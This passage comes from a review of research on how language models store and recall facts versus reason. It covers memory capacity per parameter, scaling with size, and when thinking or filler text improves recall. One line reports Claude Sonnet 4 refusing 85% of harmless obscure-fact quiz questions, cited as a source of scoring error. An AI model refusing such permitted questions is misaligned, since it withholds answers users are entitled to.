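The experiment is too weak to establish that there are two separate systems, although two such systems would produce this pattern. It used only 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, so a 15% drop amounts to four or five questions. The paper's summary refers to three families of models, but its methods section describes tests on one. The paper places reasoning in the deeper layers, but lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 of 28 as consistently specialised in reasoning. Some of the reasoning questions were also very easy. For example, one was which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is in France and France is in Europe.

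### A continuum between recall and reasoning

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat factual recall and reasoning as ends of a continuum. They compared 16 models on 24 benchmarks, which they sorted by how much the questions require a model to transform information rather than just retrieve it. So the continuum is partly built into their definitions, and it makes sense as a description of tasks.

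Their internal measurements, all on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, do not show a clean division either. One measure, the share of signals close to zero in each layer, did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in the lower layers. It also depended heavily on how the prompt ended, and adding the same final word to every question considerably changed how the benchmarks ranked on it. Anyone comparing activity on facts with activity on puzzles could therefore easily mistake an effect of formatting for a difference in how the model processes them.

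Wang and colleagues found a clearer contrast when they trained a simple classifier to predict the correct multiple-choice option from a model's internal state before it began to answer. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier's accuracy exceeded that of always choosing the most common option by 69 percentage points on school science questions, 22 on biomedical facts, 18 on logic puzzles and 11 on mathematics problems. With the other two models, the classifier did little better than that baseline on logic and mathematics.

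For at least some factual questions, then, the answer can be detected in the model's internal state before the model writes anything. It is harder to detect on reasoning questions, presumably because the model has yet to work it out. But the difference between biomedical facts and logic puzzles in Qwen is small, which fits a continuum better than a sharp boundary. Wang and colleagues make no causal claims, since they did not disable or alter any part of the models.

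### How strong the evidence for separate systems is

A part of the network can be active during recall without being necessary for it. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) gives an example from a related task, finding a computer's network address in the prompt. It ranked neurons in two ways, by how much information their activity carried and by how much harm disabling them caused. The two rankings agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models. Findings from Yang and Wang and their colleagues can suggest where to look, but experiments that change the model should carry more weight as evidence.

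The best of those experiments show that recall can fail while many other abilities remain. Merullo and colleagues edited a finished model. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Carré and colleagues (2026) instead changed pretraining, suppressing the part of the training signal linked to named entities such as people and places. Closed-book recall almost disappeared, while common-sense reasoning and answering from supplied text were preserved and often improved. Because such different interventions had similar effects, it is unlikely that either result is a quirk of the method.

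But the same pattern could appear if recall and reasoning used exactly the same machinery and recall needed it to be in better condition, because mild damage would then harm recall first. To rule this out, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms recall and spares reasoning, and damage to another part does the reverse. Of these studies, only Fartale and colleagues report both effects, on 60 prompts.

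It may not be possible to damage a model's reasoning while leaving its recall intact. A model has to understand a question before it can recall the answer, so serious damage to the mechanisms that reasoning shares with reading would probably harm recall as well. There is good evidence that models depend on narrowly used weights for rare facts and on widely shared weights for much of their reasoning. The evidence that recall and reasoning are two self-contained systems is much weaker, and the arithmetic results count against separating facts from all of mathematics.

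## How recall and reasoning grow with model size and data

If rare facts depend on weights that a model uses for little else, each new fact should take up additional storage capacity, while a method such as subtraction should take it up only once, however many problems it solves. Larger models would keep gaining facts, but a small model could reason well and still recall few of them. Researchers have tested this idea by measuring how much models can store, and by varying model size, training text and computation separately.

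### How many bits a parameter can hold

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. A fact with K equally likely values takes log₂ K bits to specify. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. If the institution could have started in any of about 500 years, the year takes about 9 bits to specify, because nine yes-or-no questions can distinguish 512 possibilities.

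Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program chose every value at random except the place of work, which followed from the employer. Models therefore could not guess the random values from patterns in the text, and the researchers knew exactly how much information the text contained. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, one person's facts came to about 47 bits, not counting the name.

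Allen-Zhu and Li used how accurately a trained model reproduced the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided by its number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter, and it hardly changed with the model's size or shape or with the type of biography. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 14 billion bits, enough for roughly 1.5 billion founding years if it stored nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li believe 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

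Real models of that size can't recall everything in Wikipedia. One reason is that a model reached 2 bits per parameter only after training on each fact about 1,000 times, usually in varied wording. With 100 exposures, it reached only 1 bit. In a single pass through a large web crawl, the capital of the United States might appear a million times, but few people's birthdays appear even 100 times.

When seven-eighths of the training text was irrelevant, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the irrelevant text. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was a factor of 1.3. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful passage, similar to printing "wikipedia.org" above each Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. The model learned which passages were worth storing without any explanation of the marker.

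Later measurements gave different figures. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random strings, which contain no facts or grammar. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and much smaller models, and found a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter.

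| Study | What the models had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5–3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | about 0.8 |

All three studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, though no single number of bits per parameter applies in every case. The 2-bit figure is the most relevant to factual recall because it comes from facts written in sentences.

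This capacity is tiny compared with the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about one bit for every 500 tokens. It can't store most of the text, so it has to rely on patterns that apply to many passages. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text than that, they memorised less about each passage and began to learn general patterns.

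### Why scores rise with the logarithm of size

Even if a model with ten times the parameters can store ten times the facts, its test scores may be only modestly higher. Allen-Zhu and Li cite two of Meta's LLaMA models, one with 70 billion parameters that scored 63.6% on tests of world knowledge and one with 7 billion that scored 48.9%. They warn against concluding from these scores that the larger model's capacity is only 1.3 times as great.

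The scores rise slowly because people write about some facts far more often than others, and models learn the common ones first. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters stores the million most-mentioned facts, one with 10 billion stores the top 10 million, and one with 100 billion stores the top 100 million. A quiz has 100 questions on the first million facts, 100 on the next 9 million and 100 on the next 90 million. The three models will answer 100, 200 and 300 questions correctly. Each tenfold increase in size adds 100 correct answers, so the score rises with the logarithm of size.

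The same models would score 1%, 10% and 100% on a quiz that sampled all 100 million facts evenly. The logarithmic relationship therefore comes partly from how test-writers choose questions, since they ask about famous and obscure things in comparable numbers even though obscure facts are far more numerous.

### Dividing a fixed training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so 6 × 10¹⁸ operations are enough to train a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens or a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens. Developers usually choose whichever model best predicts a general sample of text.

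Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked whether the best way to split a computing budget between model size and training data is the same for facts as for reasoning. They used code to represent reasoning, because reasoning is hard to define. They trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine computing budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. They tested the models on nine knowledge datasets and ten code datasets, some of which were portions of the same benchmark. The knowledge questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and the parts of MMLU that depend on knowing the subject.

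For each budget and dataset, the team measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer and fitted a curve to find the best model size. The best size for knowledge questions was larger than the best size for predicting general text, while the best size for code was smaller, with more training text. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, the team formed their hypotheses on nine of the datasets and then tested them on the other ten. The result held on both sets.

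The training text was about 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code, so knowledge may have needed more parameters than code only because the model had more facts to store. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of knowledge from about 22% to 85% and the share of code from about 11% to over 80%. The best model size grew as either share rose. But when knowledge and code made up the same share of their respective mixes, knowledge still needed more parameters, and its requirement grew faster. The two best sizes matched only when the training text had about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge.

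Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. A rule of Python's grammar applies to millions of programs, while the author of a particular novel is a separate fact. They also saw a hint of this in the code tests, where tests that included less common programming languages seemed to need larger models, perhaps because small models had been trained on too little of those languages to extract their rules.

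The evidence is strongest for small models. Retraining on different data mixes took so much compute that the team did it only at the smallest budget, where the models were far smaller than any in commercial use. The differences between knowledge and code were also clearest at the lower budgets. Code is only one kind of reasoning, so the results may not extend to logic or geometry.

Even so, the text used to compare model sizes affects which size is recommended. At the smallest budget, the recommended parameter count varied by more than 30% depending on whether that text was web pages or code, and by nearly 50% with some training mixes. At the three largest budgets, it still varied by more than 10%. A developer who chose a size by testing how well trial models predict code would probably build a model somewhat too small for the best recall.

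### Obscure facts as a measure of size

Li's study, which first appeared in April 2026 and was later revised, covers a much wider range of model sizes. It uses 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Many ask when a university, journal, museum or bridge opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Li removed questions whose answers a model could work out by a rule.

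Across 93 models with downloadable weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the average score rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). On the fourth tier, a tenfold larger model scored 30 points higher. The gain was only 7 points on the first tier, because small models already answered most of the questions correctly, and 2 points on the last, because even the largest models answered few correctly.

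The results follow this straight line partly because of how Li built the test. He sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing size. A question went into the fourth tier, for instance, if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third did not. He dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. The reference models' sizes also rise in very roughly equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and each tier counts equally. The results for the other 88 models are more impressive, because those models had no part in sorting the questions and still fall close to the same line.

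SimpleQA gives some independent support, because its makers didn't sort questions by model size. Among the ten models with published scores that Li compared, size accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Kandpal and colleagues also reported in 2023 that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of size in one family of models, with an R² of 0.98.

Most of the attention went to Li's use of the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret. He put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reproduced the analysis and found two serious problems. The original scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. Also, 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, including a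 quarter of those about researchers, many of whom shared a name with someone else. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, and the scores fitted the line less tightly.

Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. His revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and gives ranges for its size estimates. The 90% range is too wide to be much use for sizing a particular model. It extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so GPT-5.5 could have anywhere from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

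Refusals add another error, because they count as not knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older model refused 15%. Much of the gap may therefore be unrelated to what the models store.

These problems undermine the estimates for individual closed models much more than the general trend. Sturgeon and Chan, who harshly criticized the quality of the work, found that the relationship between size and recall held in all their checks.

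### The Densing Law and its exception

A model of a given size in 2026 is much better at most tasks than one of the same size in 2023. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast this improvement was happening. They defined a model's capability density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size that a reference model would need to get the same score. Density is this count divided by the model's actual size, so a 3-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. To find the effective size, the team trained a series of small reference models and fitted one curve linking size to prediction error. They fitted a second curve linking that error to test scores, partly using larger models from other developers. They then worked backwards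 through both curves to convert a model's score into its effective size.

They applied this to 29 models and five benchmarks: MMLU and tests of logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. Li uses a later figure of about 3.5 months. For example, about four months after Mistral-7B's release, the team's own MiniCPM model matched or beat it with 35% of the parameters. Tsinghua University, where half of the researchers work, attributes the gains to better model designs, training methods and data.

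Sturgeon and Chan doubt the exact rate. The reference models were tiny, with at most about 0.8 billion parameters, so the method has to extrapolate a long way. Developers have also used more and more computation to train small models, which may explain some of the rise in density. But Sturgeon and Chan agree that models of a fixed size have improved at tasks such as coding, often dramatically.

Li asked whether rare-fact recall had improved in the same way. In his data for this comparison, doubling a model's size raised recall by about 4.5 percentage points. If the density of facts in models doubled every 3.5 months, models of the same size should therefore gain about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, he found a gain of 0.13 points a month, about a tenth as much and too small to distinguish from zero.

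The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Densing Law describes the best model at each date and Li's calculation describes the average one. He also ran the same calculation on scores that developers had published for standard benchmarks, which avoids this problem:

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Monthly gain at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 2.0 points |
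| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.8 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.6 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 91% | 0.09 points |

Scores improved fastest on the tests that require more reasoning and hardly changed on the two pure recall tests. At the rate for GPQA Diamond, a model of unchanged size would gain about 24 points a year. This is the clearest evidence so far that recall and reasoning respond differently to progress in training, although only ten models had scores on SimpleQA, a recall test. Some of the GPQA gain probably comes from newer models generating more reasoning before they answer, which improves performance but has little to do with how much skill a model stores per parameter.

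The flat trend persisted when Sturgeon and Chan allowed for differences between developers and model families, left out models in thinking mode, and changed the scoring. They add, fairly, that Li has found an exception to the Densing Law rather than refuted it, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover rare facts.

Li attributes the flat trend to the fact that facts cannot be compressed. He divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language, and argues that better training shrinks only the last two. The evidence for separate systems is less clear-cut than that division, especially since arithmetic suffered along with rare facts in OLMo-2. The limit on compression also doesn't explain the whole trend. In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, changing the training text altered the amount of useful knowledge in a model of fixed size by a factor of up to 20.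 A developer could probably teach a small model more obscure facts by repeating them more often and filtering out junk. The flat trend may therefore reflect developers' priorities between 2023 and 2026, as well as a limit on what models can store.

Reasoning also improves with size. Among the 30 models with GPQA Diamond scores, size explained about half of the variation in scores, and larger models tended to score higher. But better training can make up for a lack of parameters much more easily in reasoning than in recall.

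### How often a fact appears

Model size sets how much can be stored, but how often people write about a fact largely decides whether it is among the things stored. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined the two in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system looked up more than 8,900 references in library catalogues and scored the title, authors, year, publisher and identifier. Invented details lowered the score. The results for 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, fitted this formula:

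quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of publications on the topic. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Quality stays near zero for a small model on an obscure topic, rises steadily through the middle range and levels off for a large model on a popular topic. In the middle range, a Llama model ten times larger scored about 22 points higher, and scores were about 8 points higher on a topic with ten times as many publications.

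The two quantities explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models and 74% to 94% within each family, though each family had only three to six models. The 60% isn't directly comparable to Li's 91%, because Smith and colleagues predicted the quality of about ten references at a time, while Li predicted each model's average over more than a thousand questions, where random errors tend to cancel out.

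They suggest that a network has to represent far more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap and retrieving one also picks up interference from others. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has more directions, which reduces the interference. The model recalls a fact when its signal is strong enough relative to the interference. The formula fits this explanation, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve. The models also chose which references to list and may have picked the best-known ones, so their recall of a typical paper could be worse.

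Publication counts and page views only roughly indicate how often text states a particular fact. People name a famous bridge whenever they write about it, but they seldom add the year it opened. In Li's data, models answered 73% of questions about the names of the most prominent institutions and places but only 47% of questions about their founding years. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

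The founding years of journals were 20 points easier than expected from the journals' prominence. The founding years of towns and other places were 31 points harder than expected, probably because a town's founding date usually appears only once, in the history section of its Wikipedia page. This makes SimpleQA's 119 questions about Colombian municipalities an especially hard test.

### Adding parameters or adding computation

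A larger model stores more and does more computation for each word, so its advantage over a smaller model could come from either. Two unusual designs separate the effects of storage and computation.

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each word. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but barely changes the computation per word. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) added experts while keeping the number of parameters used for each word fixed. The models kept getting better at memorising, but their reasoning stopped improving.

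The team also proved that experts of a certain width, no matter how many, cannot solve some problems about graphs (networks of points and connections). An only slightly wider dense model solves them easily. This suggests that some reasoning needs more processing at each step, which extra storage cannot replace. But the proof covers only particular graph problems and doesn't show how often the limit matters in ordinary mathematics or code.

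Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar advantage for storage. Their models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet dense models with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall, compared with 41% for active parameters.

Sturgeon and Chan showed that this last comparison exaggerates the difference between total and active parameters. Most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range that makes any relationship harder to see. When they instead compared prediction errors on the original version of the data, estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. Total size is still the better guide to what a model knows, but the controlled experiments are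 more convincing evidence of this than the survey.

Looped models pass each word's internal signals through the same stack of layers several times before choosing the next word. Four passes through ten layers take about as much computation as one pass through forty, but use only a quarter of the layer parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built two such models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens.

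In controlled experiments with invented facts, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining facts and at questions that required several steps. On most standard benchmarks, the two full-size looped models matched ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Those ordinary models came from other developers and had different training data, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that looping itself improved performance.

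Adding experts improved memory more than reasoning, and adding loops improved reasoning without increasing memory. Together, these results come close to the double dissociation that most of the editing experiments lacked. But they concern what each ability needs and don't show where in the network it happens.

Extra computation can also affect when a stored fact becomes available. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained small looped models on 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented people and tried to read the answers from the models' internal signals after each loop. All the models ended up with almost the same information about each person. But in the models with eight loops, the answers became nearly fully readable after 48% of the loops with the smallest set of people and 84% with the largest. When the team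 instead trained the models to give the answer after every loop, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop.

They also studied questions that required a chain of stored facts, with each step starting from the previous answer. The intermediate answers appeared in the signals in the right order as the loops progressed. When they replaced one intermediate answer with another, the later steps followed the replacement and the final answer changed. When they substituted signals that had reached the same intermediate answer by a different route, the model kept its original final answer in over 99.5% of cases. The later steps evidently depended on which answer the model had retrieved and hardly at all on how it had reached it.

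## Why models fail to recall facts they have stored, and when thinking helps

When a model gets a closed-book question wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. SimpleQA and similar tests score both as the same mistake, although the remedies differ. A model that lacks the fact needs more training, more parameters or an outside source, while one that has stored it may only need the question asked differently or some time to think.

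### Telling a missing fact from an inaccessible one

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to answer Oasis may have no information about the band's first concert. But if it can correctly say where Oasis first played, the fact is in its parameters, and the model can recall it when given the band but not when given the club. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

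The team built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, to separate the two kinds of failure. Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored the fact by recreating the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. The first gives the model the article's text up to the answer and asks it to continue. For example, the text about the Scottish band Love and Money lists three founding members and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The second gives the same background but ends with a direct question, because models trained to answer questions do not always continue a text as expected.

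Four more questions test recall without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, with one question in each pair worded formally and the other in everyday language. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers were right on at least one of the two storage tests, and as known only if more than half were right on each of the four recall questions. Models took the storage tests without thinking, so that they could not work out the answer, and answered the recall questions both with and without thinking.

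These standards are deliberately unequal, which makes the gap between storage and recall look larger than it would under a single standard. Without thinking, GPT-5 could answer both forward questions for 83% of the facts it had stored and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. The model can therefore recall many of the facts counted as inaccessible in one direction.

### What models store but cannot recall

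Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and graded more than 4 million answers. The table shows two of the strongest models, along with the largest and smallest they tested from Google's Gemma 3 family, whose weights anyone can download.

| Share of facts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stored | 1.9% | 4.7% | 23.6% | 85.7% |
| Stored, recalled without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
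| Stored, recalled only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Stored, not recalled even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having stored them. Thinking recovered more than half of these. Across all the models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall without thinking. When a model had not stored a fact, thinking produced the right answer less than 20% of the time.

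That difference suggests that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts they have already stored. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that hasn't stored a fact probably also lacks the related facts from which it might infer the answer. But each question concerns a single fact, so there is little to infer. The recovery figures are also slightly too high, because they count a fact as known if the model recalled it either with or without thinking, and thinking sometimes makes a model miss a fact it would otherwise recall.

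Gemini 3 Pro had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but it recalled them much less often. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 85% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63% of those from the unpopular ones. Thinking raised recall by 11 percentage points for the popular pages and 20 for the unpopular ones.

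Thinking also cut GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. In the multiple-choice versions, all 13 models found reverse questions about as easy as forward ones or easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models can recognise a connection in the reverse direction even when they cannot produce it. This is plausible, though a model can also do well on multiple choice by ruling out the other options. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

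### How this fits with the limits on size

The Gemma 3 models support the finding that small models recall fewer obscure facts because they have less room to store them, although the results above seem to conflict with it. The share of facts the models had stored rose from 14% at 1 billion parameters to 76% at 27 billion.

Larger models in this family stored more facts and seem to have had better access to them, although Calderon and colleagues argue that greater size did not necessarily improve access. In their figures, the 1-billion-parameter model could recall about 6% of its stored facts without thinking, and the 27-billion-parameter model about 47%. The number of stored but inaccessible facts still grew, because storage grew so much.

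The 95% to 98% figure also covers only the facts in WikiProfile, which all come from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training and give it priority, and the team chose such facts so that even small models would have stored some of them. Even the least-visited fifth of these pages are about subjects with their own articles. Li's test of obscure facts includes questions that even the largest models mostly got wrong, and a stranger's birthday may be in no article at all. Models may never have stored many facts of that kind. But Li's test counts only answers, so some of the facts it treats as missing may be stored but inaccessible.

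It is also unclear what counts as storing a fact. The passages average 116 words, so they give the model far more context than a bare question does. Calderon and colleagues used an AI model to remove answers that a reader could guess from the passage, but some models may have memorised the passage as a string of words. A model that can finish a sentence about Love and Money may not have stored the bassist's name in a form it can use elsewhere. Merullo and colleagues found that reciting memorised text relied even more heavily on narrowly used weights than answering fact questions did.

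*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) avoids the long passage by giving models only the first token of the right answer and letting them continue. If the answer is Michio Sugeno, that token might be "Mich". The study tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters and left out answers that were only one token long. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy.

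The first token of an answer also narrows the possibilities, so some corrections may be good guesses. But the models could solve most of these questions without the token when they reasoned and had several attempts. They also continued a correct opening more confidently than a wrong one of the same type that they had rated equally likely. Developers can't use this as a fix, because choosing the right token requires knowing the answer. When Sok and colleagues searched through possible openings without knowing the answer, accuracy improved little because the models favored their own wrong openings.

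### Switching thinking on and off in the same model

Some models let the user turn thinking on or off. The parameters stay the same, so any difference in recall comes from the thinking and not from what the model has stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared recall with thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It used questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. Those from EntityQuestions follow simple templates, such as who wrote a given book or who is married to a given person.

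They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A correct answer with a 1% chance on each attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Allowing many attempts (a large k) can therefore reveal answers that a model could produce but rarely does. Thinking stayed ahead at large k for every model on both tests, often by a wider margin as k increased. With Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If thinking merely favoured answers that were already fairly likely, models should score about the same with and without it at large k.

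More varied guessing could also raise pass@k, because a model that tries many different years will sometimes hit the right one. Calderon and colleagues checked their data for this. In most of the models trained to think, thinking made correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts, which extra variety alone cannot do. Three of the Gemma 3 models, which the team had only prompted to reason step by step, answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer correctly all eight times. So variety may explain much of Gemma's improvement, and reliable gains in recall may require training models to think.

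Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more on the questions in SimpleQA Verified that need reasoning or several steps, though there were too few of these to rule out a modest difference. This suggests that thinking helped in some way other than breaking hard questions into steps, which is how it helps in mathematics.

### Meaningless text that improves recall

One explanation for why thinking helps is that the model can use the extra computation whatever words it writes. Each token before the answer adds another pass through the model's layers, and so another chance to retrieve the fact. This fits Massoli and colleagues' finding that stored facts in looped models sometimes became available only after several passes.

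Gekhman and colleagues tested the idea by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. The model then answered with this filler in its context.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler in place of thinking | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal thinking | about 28% | about 57% |

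The last row comes from a later experiment that left out 25 questions from the first test and 39 from the second, which could shift those scores by a point or two. Even so, filler clearly produced most of the improvement on a single attempt. The length of the filler matters, not just being in thinking mode, because a single "Let me think" helped less than the full-length filler.

In one case, the model had to say when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking, but gave the correct year, 2018, when it thought first. In its thinking, it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It answered 2018 again when the thinking was replaced with long filler, but was wrong when the thinking was replaced with the single short sentence.

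On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved results until the input reached about 2,000 tokens. Results then declined steadily as more filler lengthened the input to 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

Filler has also helped other models, but not all. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that on a task called two-fact addition, 50 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Moonshot's Kimi from 27.3% to 35.6%. DeepSeek's model gained 3 points from 50 dots, and a large Qwen model did not improve on this task. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because a model processes text from left to right and cannot start retrieving an answer before it reaches the question.

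### Recalling related facts

Filler never helped as much as real thinking, and over many attempts the content of the thinking mattered more. When Gekhman and colleagues read what the models had written, they found few logical steps. The models mostly listed possible answers, planned searches and recalled facts about the same subject. The team suspected that these related facts made the answer easier to retrieve, as remembering a colleague's office might bring back their name.

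Testing this took several steps:

1. A second model extracted the facts from the thinking and dropped any that only repeated the question.
2. It removed any statement that gave away the correct answer, and any that gave away the answer the model had chosen.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again with thinking off and the remaining facts in its prompt.
4. For comparison, it also answered with meaningless text of similar length in place of the facts.

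The short list of facts recovered most of the pass@k improvement from full thinking and did much better than the meaningless text. On EntityQuestions, putting the list where the thinking would normally go matched full thinking with far fewer tokens. The list could still mention the answer in another context, so the team also tried removing every fact that mentioned it, which reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it.

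Asked who the tenth king of Nepal was, the model with thinking off wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The team then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off. It answered correctly again. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

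Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain from thinking to this kind of recall. That is reasonable for the results over many attempts, but in the table above, filler alone can account for most of the gain on a single attempt. Both explanations can be true, since writing out the kings of Nepal provides both related facts and additional computation.

### When the recalled facts are false

A model that supplies its own hints can also mislead itself. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check every fact in up to 100 samples of thinking for each question. They separated the samples whose facts were all correct from those with at least one false statement, and compared the final answers:

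| Right answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash | All recalled facts correct | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These differences exaggerate the harm, because a question on an obscure subject will produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared samples of thinking about the same question, using only questions with at least ten samples that contained false facts and ten that didn't. The samples with false facts still had fewer correct answers, but the gap was much smaller. When the researchers fitted a line relating the two success rates across questions, the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, compared with the slope of 1 expected if false facts made no difference.

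This is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that false intermediate facts do some damage. The researchers did not insert false facts to test their effect, so a bad start to the thinking could have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer. They also calculated that keeping only thinking whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But anyone able to check every fact with a search engine could usually look up the answer itself.

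### Thinking for longer

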